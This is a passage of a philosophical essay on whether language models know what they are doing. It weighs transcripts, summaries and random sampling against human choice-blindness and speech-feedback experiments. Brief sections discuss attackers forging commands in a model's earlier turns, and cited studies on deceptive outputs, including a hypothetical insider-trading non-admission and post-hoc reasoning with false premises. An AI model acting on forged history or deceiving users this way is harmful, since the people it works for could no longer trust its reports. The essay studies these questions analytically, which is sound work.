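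A developer can also replace the network during a conversation. Suppose the log-file agent starts on Claude Fable 5.1 and the developer's program then switches to Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the servers drop the first model's reasoning because the second model can't read it. The command and the tool's reply remain in the assistant's and user's turns. If an agent is a network together with its window, a new agent has taken over the job. Asked what it is doing, the new agent could correctly say that it is deleting old log files, but if it said "I started with the shop's folder," it would be claiming its predecessor's act as its own. Clark allows that two persons might share the same memories, as two personalities in one body arguably do, but sharing a memory of an act would not make both of them the one who acted.

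### Text that other people can edit

Kim Sterelny has objected that notebooks, unlike the inside of the head, lie in a contested space where other people can deceive and sabotage. Signals between parts of the body need little checking because those parts evolved to cooperate, whereas perception has to cope with animals and people who benefit from misleading others. The transcript is clearly in the contested space, since a user, a developer or an attacker may be able to write in it.

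A model that receives the forged backup command in place of its own will probably report that it is backing up the logs. Both views predict this report, so it doesn't favor either. They differ on whether the forger has deceived a reader, as the reading view holds, or damaged a memory, as the extended view holds. Damaging a memory may be the more serious wrong, since Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter as much as interfering with the person.

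Clark accepts much of what Sterelny says and draws from it the criterion that the less a system checks a source, the more that source resembles memory. Viewers of a short film often miss large changes to a scene while they attend to something else. He suggests that this happens because the brain uses the scene as a substitute for memory and doesn't check it. By this criterion, Otto's notebook would stop being part of him if he noticed that someone was adding false entries and became cautious.

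For language models, this means that experiments could investigate where the boundary between agent and record lies, and training could move it. A model that relies on its earlier turns without checking them is treating them as memory. If it learns to suspect forgeries, it treats those turns as evidence instead. That suspicion would make the model safer, but by Clark's criterion it would also make the earlier turns less a part of the model.

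Developers can avoid this trade-off by having software outside the network do the checking, as Anthropic's servers do for earlier reasoning. The network can then rely on the reasoning it receives. Anthropic says one purpose of this check is to prevent anyone from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, possibly hostile set. But the check doesn't protect the visible turns, so a developer who omits the reasoning can still send an altered command.

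### Reasoning that disappears between turns

Suppose that before its first command, the agent reasoned that the shop probably prepares monthly reports, and set the limit at thirty days to keep anything the next report would need. Anthropic treats a series of tool calls and results as a single turn, so the reasoning stays available while the agent goes from folder to folder. When the user's question starts a new turn, older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 lose the reasoning, and the servers process the conversation "as if the thinking blocks were never there."

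Rebuilding the cache does not restore what the model had, because the text is now different. The keys and values at each position depend on the positions before it, so those at the command differ from the ones the agent used when it continued its work. They now come from a conversation in which the command directly follows the request, as if someone had torn a page out of Otto's notebook and renumbered the rest. The model can still say that it is deleting files older than thirty days. If the user asks why it chose thirty, it might work out the point about monthly reports again, or it might say that thirty days is a standard period, but it could not tell from the window which was the reason.

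When Anthropic's servers clear old tool results, they replace each one with placeholder text showing that it was removed. Claude can then at least say that it no longer has the output.

A newer model, which keeps its reasoning, has more information than the user. According to Anthropic, the user sees at most a summary of the reasoning written by a different model, and many models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. The developer's program stores the full reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back without being able to read it. Martin Davies had suggested to Clark that a notebook differs from a mind because other people can read it. The stored reasoning is unlike such a notebook because only the model and certain related models can read it, even though the developer's program holds it.

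### Summaries in place of the transcript

To replace the transcript of a long job with a summary, Anthropic by default has the model write down the state of the task, the next steps and what it has learned, and warns it that the raw history "will be replaced with this summary." Clark's title refers to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and depends on notes, photographs and tattoos. A model working from such a summary is in much the same position, but it may not have written the summary itself. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, normally has the same model write the summary but lets developers choose another.

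The summary can also present what the model did as something the user has told it. In the simple method Anthropic recommends to developers who do their own summarizing, the summary and the next instruction go into a single user message, and none of the model's earlier turns remain. OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item that carries over key parts of the earlier state and reasoning and isn't meant for people to read.

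| What happens to the history | What the model still has | What it can say about the log-file job |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stays | Request, reasoning, command, result | The task, the age limit and the stated reason for it |
| Earlier reasoning goes | Request, command, result | The task and the limit, with a reason only if it works one out again |
| Old tool results go | Request, command, placeholder, perhaps reasoning | The task and the limit, but perhaps not the outcome |
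| A summary replaces it | Summary and next instruction | Whatever the writer of the summary included |

Suppose the summary reads "Old logs deleted from the first folder. Next: the other two." It is always present, easy to reach and trusted, so it meets Clark and Chalmers's three conditions for being part of the agent. If the model wrote it, it also meets the disputed fourth condition better than the original command did, because the model wrote it as a statement of what it had done. The summary also guides what the model does next, as a shopping list would, and the model can say that it is clearing out old logs while doing it.

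A summary written by another model would meet the first three conditions just as well. The agent would then rely on the other model's testimony about what it did as if it were its own memory. Whichever model writes the summary may also leave something out. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own instructions when the standard summary drops something that a later turn needs. In this example, the summary has dropped the thirty-day limit, so the agent might delete everything older than a week from the second folder and sincerely report that it is continuing the same job.

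## What people know of their own acts when the result is secretly changed

An agent that works from a faulty summary can sincerely report that it is continuing a job when it has started doing something else. People also confabulate, which means they give sincere but false accounts of what they did and why. Sceptics about the contrast between people and language models argue from this that people learn much of what they are doing by observing themselves and interpreting what they observe. On this view, a model that reads back its delete command before answering the user would be doing roughly what a person does, with fewer kinds of evidence.

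The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case for this view in their 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their experiments, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarizes the result as a preference of almost four to one for the far-right pair over the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position, and people described differences in the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior as an onlooker would, by working out what would plausibly have caused it.

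The philosopher Peter Carruthers extends the idea from the causes of choices to thoughts and decisions. He argues that people know their own decisions by applying the same ability they use to interpret others to what they themselves see, hear and feel, including their inner speech. This goes further than Paul's account, in which a person infers her action from an intention she already knows.

Anscombe could accept the result with the stockings. When she asks "Why?", she is asking for a person's reasons, and the position of the stockings was a cause of the choice but not anyone's reason for it. Someone can know that she is picking the right-hand pair without knowing that its position influenced her. Her stated reason might be genuine, if the position made that pair look better to her and she chose it for its looks. We also can't tell from the experiment who was mistaken, because the effect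 of position shows up only across the group.

### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to catch people in a false explanation. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter laid both pictures face down and slid one across the table, and on some trials the participant picked it up and explained the choice. Each participant saw fifteen pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

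The researchers excluded two people who saw through a badly performed trick. The others noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. The total rose to no more than 26 percent after an interview in which participants learned about the trick and could sort through their pictures. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 percent believed they would have noticed such a swap.

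Independent raters found that people explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and certainty as their real ones. Some participants cited a feature that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blond woman. Others seemed to remember the original face. One said "because she smiled" about a picture of a solemn woman.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this "choice blindness" as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. The 2005 article also raises a more radical possibility, that people make up most of their ordinary explanations too. The similarity between the two sets of explanations is weak evidence for that, because a person who believes she chose the face in her hand will explain that choice as confidently as any other, whether or not her explanations are usually accurate.

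Later experiments tested opinions instead of choices between faces. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people fill in a survey about moral questions and secretly reversed some of their answers. According to Wu, participants noticed between a third and a half of such reversals at the time, and some defended the opposite of what they had said. Wu adds that reversed political answers shifted people's voting intentions in a 2013 study, and that the human participants in *Aligning to Illusions* missed 91 percent of swaps when they compared answers written by AI. Someone who defends a reversed answer is trusting what looks like her own record of her opinion. She is much like a model that accepts a forged command in its own turn, except that the record concerns what she thinks rather than what she is doing.

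### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

Johansson and colleagues didn't tell participants to look out for swaps because they wanted to imitate ordinary life, where people have no reason to be suspicious. They had "no doubt" that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. But a person who isn't looking for swaps may also notice one and not mention it.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen when they see something surprising. In the first of two experiments, 41 people chose between color photographs on a computer. On eight trials, the computer displayed the photograph they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen, and they looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice. They objected to 56 percent of these swaps. Afterwards, the researchers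 revealed the manipulation and showed them all the pairs. Participants then identified 83 percent of the swaps they had not objected to, with few false alarms. Ten of the 41 had objected to the first swap they saw, but 31 identified it later. Participants' pupils widened at swaps whether or not they objected.

Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of those who objected to only some swaps said they had thought they pressed the wrong key. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with surprise but still gave reasons for the picture on the screen, and so was playing along rather than confabulating.

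The second experiment, like the 2005 study, used black-and-white faces, and its evidence is more mixed. The 23 participants objected to 60 percent of the swaps, but later picked out only 29 percent of those they hadn't objected to. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither objected to nor picked out afterwards. They may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or their brains may have registered a mismatch they were never aware of. Grassi and colleagues prefer the first explanation, and point out that people are bad at remembering unfamiliar faces. An earlier pupil study had favored the second.

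Grassi and colleagues call their evidence for unreported detection conclusive. That is fair for the color photographs, but the 2005 card trick gave people less chance to notice. It involved three swaps instead of eight, the deception was skilled, and participants had no obvious computer error to blame. They could also pick out swaps afterwards and still found few. The newer study does establish that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone has missed a swap.

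It is less clear how much people's interest in the choice affects whether they notice a swap. A financial incentive made no difference in the experiment with color photographs, though the participants were already highly motivated. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports no effect of personal relevance. But Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children detected about 85 percent of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which people caught almost every change to their answers about misconduct such as cheating in exams. People may remember what they have done or what they usually buy better than which of two strangers they found more attractive.

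### The choice and the pointing

An Anscombean reply starts from the fact that a participant explains her choice of face after she has finished choosing. Anscombe described knowledge of what one *is doing*, and while the participant points at the photograph on the left, she knows that she is pointing at it. If the experimenter had asked "What are you doing?" at that moment, she would have answered correctly. Her later mistake is about which face was on the card.

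She also knows her act under some descriptions better than others. She can know that she pointed at the card on the left without remembering the face, but to know that she chose the blond woman, she must have seen and remembered the woman's hair color. If she later says that she chose a woman with dark hair, she has made the kind of mistake an observer makes, and she should correct what she said.

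Johansson and colleagues had earlier run a computer version that comes closer to testing what people know of an act in progress. Twenty people moved a cursor to whichever of two abstract patterns they preferred. On some trials the patterns switched places while the cursor was moving, and a brief flash of the screen hid the switch. Participants detected 19 percent of these switches.

Suppose that someone is moving the cursor to the upper position because she prefers the pattern there. After the change, she is still moving it to the upper position and knows that she is. But she is no longer moving it to the pattern she prefers, although she thinks she is. Like a painter whose tin turns out to hold the wrong color, she is relying on an opinion she formed by looking. The experiment therefore fits Anscombe's account, but it also shows how much an agent's knowledge of her act depends on observation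 under that account, since she can stop knowing what she is doing, under the description she cares about, in half a second because something moved.

A more recent experiment by Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), *The right face at the wrong place*, suggests that people retain knowledge of their movements even when it misleads them about their choice. People rejected the outcome they wanted, with very high confidence, when they had reached it through an incorrect action. They apparently relied more on what their hand had done than on the face in front of them. This poses a problem for the claim that people infer their choices only from the results, but it is compatible with the interpretive view, because a person could use her knowledge of the movement as evidence about what she had chosen.

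The Anscombean reply can't explain choice blindness by poor memory alone. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that forgetting isn't enough to produce the effect. Trust in the experimenter or indifference between the faces may also be needed. But even then, the experiments wouldn't test people's knowledge of what they are doing at the time.

The reply also has a drawback, because many actions take minutes or hours, and an agent in the middle of one has to know what she has done so far. In the card trick, the picture was out of sight for only about two seconds, and people usually accepted the wrong one. If someone can lose track of her choice that quickly, others can also mislead her about how far she has got with a longer job. When the user questions the log-file agent between folders, part of what it has to know is what it has already done. For that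 part, people may be little better off than a model that relies on its transcript. The experiments with photographs don't address what the model knows about a command while writing it.

### Hearing a word one did not say

An experimenter can change what a person hears herself say while she is still saying the word. *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) analyzed data from 78 Swedish speakers who heard their own voices through sound-isolating headsets. They did a Stroop task, naming the color of letters that spelled the name of a color, often a different one. As they did so, the researchers secretly recorded them saying the Swedish words for "gray" and "green," which sound alike. On four of the 250 trials, when a participant correctly said one of these words, the headset blocked it and played her recording of the other. The question "What did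 you say?" then appeared on the screen.

The researchers discarded failed exchanges and any that followed a participant's first detection, which left 155. Participants detected 32 percent of the exchanges when the inserted word started within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the spoken one, and few were certain. They detected over half when the timing was worse. Their answers on the 91 undetected exchanges varied.

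| Response after saying "gray" and hearing "green" | Number |
|---|---|
| Answered "green" | 35 |
| Corrected herself without prompting, for example with "I mean gray" | 15 |
| Answered "gray," but later said that this was a correction | 27 |
| Answered "gray," with no clear evidence of what she believed | 14 |

Lind and colleagues count the first three rows, 85 percent of the undetected exchanges, as cases where people believed they had said the inserted word. They contrast comparator theories with inferential ones. On a comparator theory, a speaker starts with a clear message and checks her voice against it, so she should notice a wrong word at once. On an inferential theory, which they trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, she may begin with only a rough idea and uses her voice as evidence of what she has said. In *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic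 monitoring*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) call their version of the inferential theory the "self-comprehension" hypothesis.

The results are better evidence for a claim about which word came out than for one about what the speaker meant. The 42 responses in the middle two rows came from people who thought they had said the wrong word and corrected it. They could do this only because they knew which word they should have said. They treated the mismatch as a mistake in performance, like pressing the wrong button, but they had in fact said the right word.

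This looks like evidence for Donnellan's two-factor account, since these speakers knew what they meant to say but relied on hearing themselves to tell whether they had said it. It is more troubling for Anscombe than the swapped photographs, because the speaker had just done what she meant to do and then denied having done it. An Anscombean can answer that misleading evidence can destroy knowledge that didn't come from evidence. A convincing liar might persuade a woman that she never locked her door, even though she knew she was locking it as she turned the key. In the same way, the speaker may have known she was saying "gray" until what she heard through the headset convinced her otherwise. The experiment can't rule this out, since the question appeared only after she had finished the word.

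Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, replied to three objections published by a group of critics. The critics had included the discarded trials and calculated a detection rate of 73 percent, which they took to show that hearing can't be the main way people know what they say. Lind and colleagues answered that a participant who has caught one exchange starts looking for others, so later trials no longer reflect ordinary speech. They also reported the detection rate for each person's first exchange alone, which was 38 percent. Earlier detections can't affect that rate, and it doesn't depend on which later trials are dropped. Most of these exchanges still went undetected.

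The critics also doubted that the inserted word worked as the speaker's own voice. People hear themselves partly through the bones of the skull, which the headset couldn't imitate, and any other voice might have confused them just as much. Lind and colleagues accepted this, concluding that speakers may listen to anyone's speech, if it is plausible in context, to help establish what they themselves have said. This concession broadens the inferential theory but makes the experiment less informative about the normal role of one's own voice.

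The critics' remaining objection concerned the Stroop task, in which both words are ready to be spoken and the speaker has to suppress one. Lind and colleagues replied that the task makes it unusually easy to keep track of one's words, since every trial has a correct answer that was just on the screen. They also regard competition between possible words as normal in speech. Both sides have a point, but the inserted word was always the one the speaker was trying not to say, so hearing it was good evidence of a familiar kind of slip. Lind and colleagues themselves expect that people who called a picture of a cat a "cat" would not believe they had said "mat", even if they heard themselves say it through a headset. So even on their theory, speakers weigh what they hear against what it would have made sense to say.

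The headset changed what the speaker heard, but she had already said "gray" and had evidence of it from her muscles and the bones of her skull. By contrast, when someone replaces a model's token before the model reads it back, the replacement becomes part of the text the model continues. If the token belongs to a command that hasn't run yet, the swap can change what the command does as well as what the model believes about it.

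### Drawing with a hidden hand

The experiments on movement come closest to testing what people know of an act still under way, because participants have to respond to the change to finish. In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) had people trace lines straight ahead on a graphics tablet. A mirror hid the moving hand and showed a line from a computer screen. The line matched the path of the stylus on normal trials, but on others the computer tilted it, so people could keep it straight only by moving their hand at an angle. They did so without realizing which way their hand was going.

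This is a clear failure of self-knowledge, but not obviously of the kind Anscombe described. As with the physiologist's device, a person may know the effect she is producing better than the path of her arm. Someone tracing a line in the mirror can know that she is keeping it straight, as she set out to do. If she also says that she is moving her hand straight forward, she is wrong about her own movement while she is making it. Anyone who counts that movement among her intentional actions has to admit that she lacks knowledge of it.

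The result is a bigger problem for Pickard's account, which bases knowledge of action on inner awareness of the body. Participants could feel their hands throughout, but what they saw in the mirror overrode what they felt. The result is also a problem for Schwenkler, who holds that an agent's perception belongs to her practical knowledge because it guides the action. Participants used the sight of the line to correct their hands but didn't know they were correcting them. So guiding the action isn't enough to make perception part of practical knowledge, and the thermostat comparison applies to people too. The processing that steered participants' hands didn't inform what they said about their hands, though they could give a true report about the line.

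People do notice larger changes. In *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, participants walked toward targets in virtual reality and judged whether the movement they saw was their own. They accepted it as their own in 95.7 percent of unaltered trials, but in only 6 percent of trials where the display turned their path by 30 degrees. On average, they began to reject the display at a deviation of about 15 degrees. A second mental task made them accept deviations of 10 to 15 degrees more often but didn't change the routes they walked, so they could evidently steer as well as before while knowing less about how they were moving.

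Some mistakes of this kind seem to come from relying on one's intentions rather than one's eyes. In *Body ownership increases the interference between observed and executed movements*, participants were told to draw straight lines while they watched a virtual body draw ellipses. Their own hands began to trace ellipses too. During the task they felt that they were drawing ellipses, but afterwards they said that they had really drawn lines. The researchers suggest that people's awareness of their voluntary actions depends more on the movements they intend than on those they make. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an onlooker doesn't fit this case well, because an onlooker who relied on sight would have reported ellipses. Paul's account fits it better, because a person who infers her action from her intention will make this mistake when her hand does something else.

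## Whether random sampling keeps a model from knowing what it will write next

When people mean to draw lines but their hands trace ellipses, their intentions don't fully control what they produce. A language model is always in this position to some degree, because software picks each token at random after the forward pass has ended, and the network can't know the outcome in advance. This may seem to imply that the model can't know what it is about to write, and learns what it is doing only by reading the result.

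### From scores to a drawn token

A forward pass ends by giving every token in the vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. $T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the network that controls how evenly the formula spreads the probability.

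Suppose a model can choose among only three tokens, "Deleting," "Clearing" and "Removing," with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, the formula doubles the scores before taking exponentials, so the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

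One can also write the draw as adding random noise to the scores and taking the largest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Each $u_i$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If the noise for the three words at temperature 1 happens to be 0.2, 1.6 and −0.5, the totals are 2.2, 2.6 and −0.5, and "Clearing" is chosen although "Deleting" had the higher score. This method gives the same probabilities as the softmax. It works like setting three alarm clocks that ring at random times, at average rates of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and choosing the word whose clock rings first. The clock for "Deleting" rings first with probability 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. In this formulation, the next token depends on the network's scores, the temperature and the noise. The temperature normally stays fixed throughout a reply, so the only source of unpredictability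 is the noise, which the network never receives.

### The barrier argument

Someone might argue that random sampling keeps a model from knowing which token it is writing except by reading it. On this argument, there is no fact about which token comes next for the network to know until the token is drawn, and the network can then learn that fact only by receiving the token as input.

There is probably a fact about which token will come next even before it is drawn. Computers usually calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed. If a developer fixes the seed, the noise for every later step is settled before the model writes anything, and anyone with the seed, the temperature and the scores could work out the next token. This wouldn't help the network predict the token, because it doesn't receive the seed. The argument therefore has to rest on the network's lack of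 access to the noise, whether or not the future is open.

A better test is to remove the randomness by using greedy decoding. The text and the network together then determine every token of the reply, apart from rounding differences. If randomness were all that kept the model from knowing what it will write, the model should now know it.

The network doesn't receive the temperature as an input. Given the same text, it computes the same activations and scores at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) as at temperature 1, so greedy decoding can't give a forward pass any knowledge that it lacks under sampling. Shkolnikov (2026) similarly argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that taking the top token applies a fixed rule to the scores and adds no act of choosing inside the model.

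The draw does affect whether a state of the network matches what the model writes. Suppose a state represents `-delete` as the next part of the command. Under greedy decoding `-delete` always follows, while under sampling `-print` occasionally does. An unlucky draw can therefore keep the model from knowing what it will write in that run, just as, on Özaltun's reading, the writer at Anscombe's blackboard knows what she is writing there only if the chalk works. But a small chance of `-print` need not undermine the model's knowledge in the other runs, even if the model is then right partly by luck. Otherwise, a person using chalk that fails one time in fifty would not know what she was writing even when the chalk worked.

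Later output can also be determined before it is present anywhere in the network. When someone has typed 17 × 23 into a calculator but not yet pressed the equals key, the answer is determined, but the calculator doesn't contain it. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked each of two small models to guess the heights of random British adults, one after another, under greedy decoding. They collected 69 sequences of 60 guesses, each with a different starting height, and tried to predict later guesses from the activations at earlier positions. The predictions were somewhat accurate a short way ahead but quickly got worse at longer distances, even though greedy decoding had determined the whole sequence from the start.

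The predictions improved as a sequence grew. For output eight tokens ahead, the activations eventually accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in one model and almost all of it in the other. Yan and colleagues suggest that a prompt written by a person leaves the network uncertain about how to continue, and that the network's own text gradually reduces this uncertainty. The improvement could instead come from repetition, since greedy decoding often makes small models repeat themselves, and a repeating sequence is easy to predict. With 69 sequences and thousands of activations at each position, a regression can also pick up chance patterns. The weak predictions over long distances may understate what the network stores, because a linear regression can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Still, the experiment gives no sign that removing the randomness lets a model foresee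 its whole reply.

So removing the randomness wouldn't be enough to give a model such foresight, but randomness may still be one of the obstacles. Whether it takes away knowledge the model would otherwise have depends on what the model is supposed to know.

### Knowing the answer but not the wording

Suppose that a user asks for the capital of Australia and some background, and the model writes a reply of 200 tokens. If each token had a probability of 0.98 when the software drew it, the probability of that exact wording was

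$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$$

or about 2 percent. A model that predicted this wording in advance would be wrong 98 times out of 100. Yet nearly every reply that the software might have drawn says that the capital is Canberra, so it may be all but certain that the model will answer "Canberra."

Anscombe's point about descriptions applies here. A person who answers the same question on the phone knows that she is telling her friend the capital is Canberra, but she probably couldn't have predicted whether she would begin with "It's" or "That's." The barrier argument shows at most that a model can't know its act under a description that mentions tokens the scores leave open. For many tokens, the scores leave little open. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured a median entropy of 0.02 in one large model's own chat replies, which is the entropy when one token has a probability of about 99.7 percent and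 a single rival has the rest.

To know that it will answer "Canberra", a model would need more than a high probability of doing so. Something in the network would have to settle the answer while the wording is still open. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports evidence of such a state in models that write out reasoning before they answer. The researchers could read the final answer from the activations before the reasoning began. They could also change the answer by altering the activations along the direction that encoded it, and some of the written reasoning then used false premises to support the wrong answer. The state therefore helped to produce the answer, even though the software randomly sampled every word of the long text in between.

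This defense doesn't work where a single token decides what the model does. Shkolnikov asked two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, questions about records, such as whether an equipment log with seven warnings contained more than five. Even when a model gave the true answer, "Yes," a higher probability, the software sometimes drew "No." Sampling software commonly discards unlikely tokens before the draw, but the false answer remained after this step in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false.

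Before such a draw, the model could know that it was going to answer the question about the log, but it could hardly know that it was going to say yes. If some state in the network had already fixed the answer as "Yes," a drawn "No" is a slip, like pressing Button B after saying "Now I press Button A." If the network had only given "Yes" a probability of, say, 0.8, no answer had been fixed, so a drawn "No" is not a slip.

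### Signatures, darts and coins

Chance also affects what people do. A person never signs her name exactly the same way twice, because small variations in her nerves and muscles alter each stroke. She still knows that she is signing her name, because the variations affect only details she wasn't trying to control. A darts player knows that she is throwing at the bullseye, but variations she can't foresee help decide whether she hits it, so hitting it doesn't show that she knew she would. A model that might write either "It's" or "That's" is like the signer, while one that might write either "Yes" or "No" is more like the darts player.

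A commenter on *There is no one there*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked what a person would experience if it were possible "to run a human at temperature zero," without the noise of a biological nervous system. Whatever the answer, someone signing her name would learn nothing new about what she was doing from having a perfectly steady hand. Unlike a model, though, she can correct a stroke while she is making it. A model receives each sampled token complete and can respond only with later ones.

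People sometimes let chance decide on purpose. A woman who can't choose between two restaurants might toss a coin, and she has to look at it to find out where she will eat. But once she sets off for the Thai restaurant, she knows where she is going as agents normally do, without having to observe her own walk. Similarly, even if a model has to read "Clearing" to learn that the software drew it, it might not need observation to know what it goes on to do with that word.

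The comparison is imperfect because the coin toss only picks a destination for the woman. She still has to go there, and she can ignore the result if it disappoints her. The software's draw also carries out part of the action, because it puts a word into the reply.

Shkolnikov imagines a system that makes one statement about trading on insider information and another about admitting this to the user. A separate coin toss for each statement decides whether it contains "will" or "will not," so a quarter of the time the system announces that it will trade and will not admit it. The statements describe a deception, but nothing in the system chose them in order to deceive. A language model differs because its later scores depend on the tokens already drawn. Once the software has drawn "will" in the first statement, the network can make either "will" or "will not" more likely in the second. So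 chance can begin a course of action that the network then continues in an organized way, as the woman does after the toss.

### Thinking of an object

The game of twenty questions, which Shanahan and colleagues used as a comparison, is a useful test of whether a model can settle on something without writing it down. On their account, a chat system can answer the yes-or-no questions without having thought of any object. Every object is possible at first. Answering that the object isn't alive rules out tigers and oak trees, and then answering that it is smaller than a car rules out bridges. At the end, the system can name any object that is left.

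Shkolnikov's version of the argument is stricter. A user asks a model to choose secretly among ten numbered options and to respond only with "DONE." After that reply, every run has the same transcript and so the same model state. If the model later claims to have chosen 3 in one run and 7 in another, the difference must have come from a later random draw. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for cases where researchers treat such a claim as evidence of an earlier choice.

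When Shkolnikov tried this with Gemma and Qwen, their later answers were spread across all ten options. When the transcript instead identified number 8 as the model's secret choice, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9 percent. In another condition, the software drew a choice and added it to the transcript, and the model kept that choice in about 99 percent of continuations. When asked why it had made that choice, the model gave reasons that suited whichever option the software had drawn, much as people gave reasons for the photograph in their hand.

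The barrier argument thus leaves out a role of random sampling, which lets a model choose 3 in one game and 8 in another. Without random sampling, a model given the same request would settle on the same option in every run, or on none. Once the model has chosen, it can keep to its choice because the choice is in its context window.

A model could still make a hidden choice that is the same in every run. The evidence that a model settles on a food before it writes anything is about this kind of choice, because the request and the network determine the food. Training can also give a model a lasting secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes training conversations in which an assistant gives hints about a word such as "gold" but refuses to reveal it. A model trained this way could keep the word in its parameters across conversations, though the researchers chose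 the word.

*Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* found that when a prompt names a concept and tells a model to think about it, the model's activations represent that concept above a baseline level, even in a model with only 270 million parameters. So models don't seem to have difficulty with twenty questions because of a general inability to hold something in mind without writing it. The game also requires a model to make a choice that its input leaves open and keep that choice from one turn to the next.

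### Keeping a secret number or word

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, looked for hidden choices in 17 models. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then filled in the model's reply that it had thought of one. From that same starting point, they asked 200 times whether the number was 1, and did the same for each of the other nine numbers. If a player picks a number and answers honestly, her rates of "Yes" for the ten numbers add up to 1. For eleven of the models, the sum was below 0.05 because they almost always answered "No."

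A few models came close to 1, including a version of GPT-4o with a sum of 1.085. This was probably a coincidence, since the same model's sum was 2.18 when it had to think of a number from 1 to 3, and 0.08 for a number from 1 to 20. A strong habit of answering "No" could hide a preference for a particular number, so the test reveals more about the models' answers than about their activations.

In a longer game, Huang and colleagues asked models to imagine an object and compare it with others. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 trials, most often after 30 to 40 questions. A contradiction might be calling the object both larger than a car and smaller than a soccer ball. The researchers infer that the models were checking each question against their earlier answers, which becomes harder as the answers accumulate, whereas a person can compare the new question with the object she has in mind.

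Newer models may well stay consistent for longer, but consistency alone wouldn't show that they had chosen anything. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) describes a test in which a simulated user sometimes guesses words that the model's answers have already ruled out, to catch it in a contradiction. A model could pass by keeping careful track of the transcript.

A model that changes its account of its secret may not have changed its mind either. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), one model chooses from ten numbers or ten entities, and another questions it. Shkolnikov reports that the first model's account of its choice drifted during the game and that the researchers interpreted this as a change in its beliefs. In Shkolnikov's own experiment, similar drift appeared when the transcript contained no choice and almost disappeared when it contained one, so the first model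 may have had no belief to change.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that a model can't pass just by giving answers that fit the transcript. In Hangman, one player chooses a word and the other guesses its letters. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular one of five candidates that fit the letters so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the other four. Each score below is the percentage of 50 games that the model passed.

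| What the model keeps between turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the visible conversation | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| All its private reasoning as well | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| A short private note, rewritten each turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model can succeed using only the visible conversation. Suppose "cat" and "car" both fit the letters so far, and the user guesses T. The correct answer is yes if the player chose "cat" and no if the player chose "car". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the model has the same probability of saying yes in each, and that probability can't be right for both words.

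The proof assumes that the same conversation could be consistent with either word. It therefore doesn't exclude a model that picks "cat" every time it receives the same invitation to play. Such a model would answer consistently, and the user still couldn't tell which word it had picked. Like Shkolnikov's argument, the proof rules out only a secret that can differ between runs with the same text. The low scores in the table show that the four models didn't reliably keep to a fixed word either.

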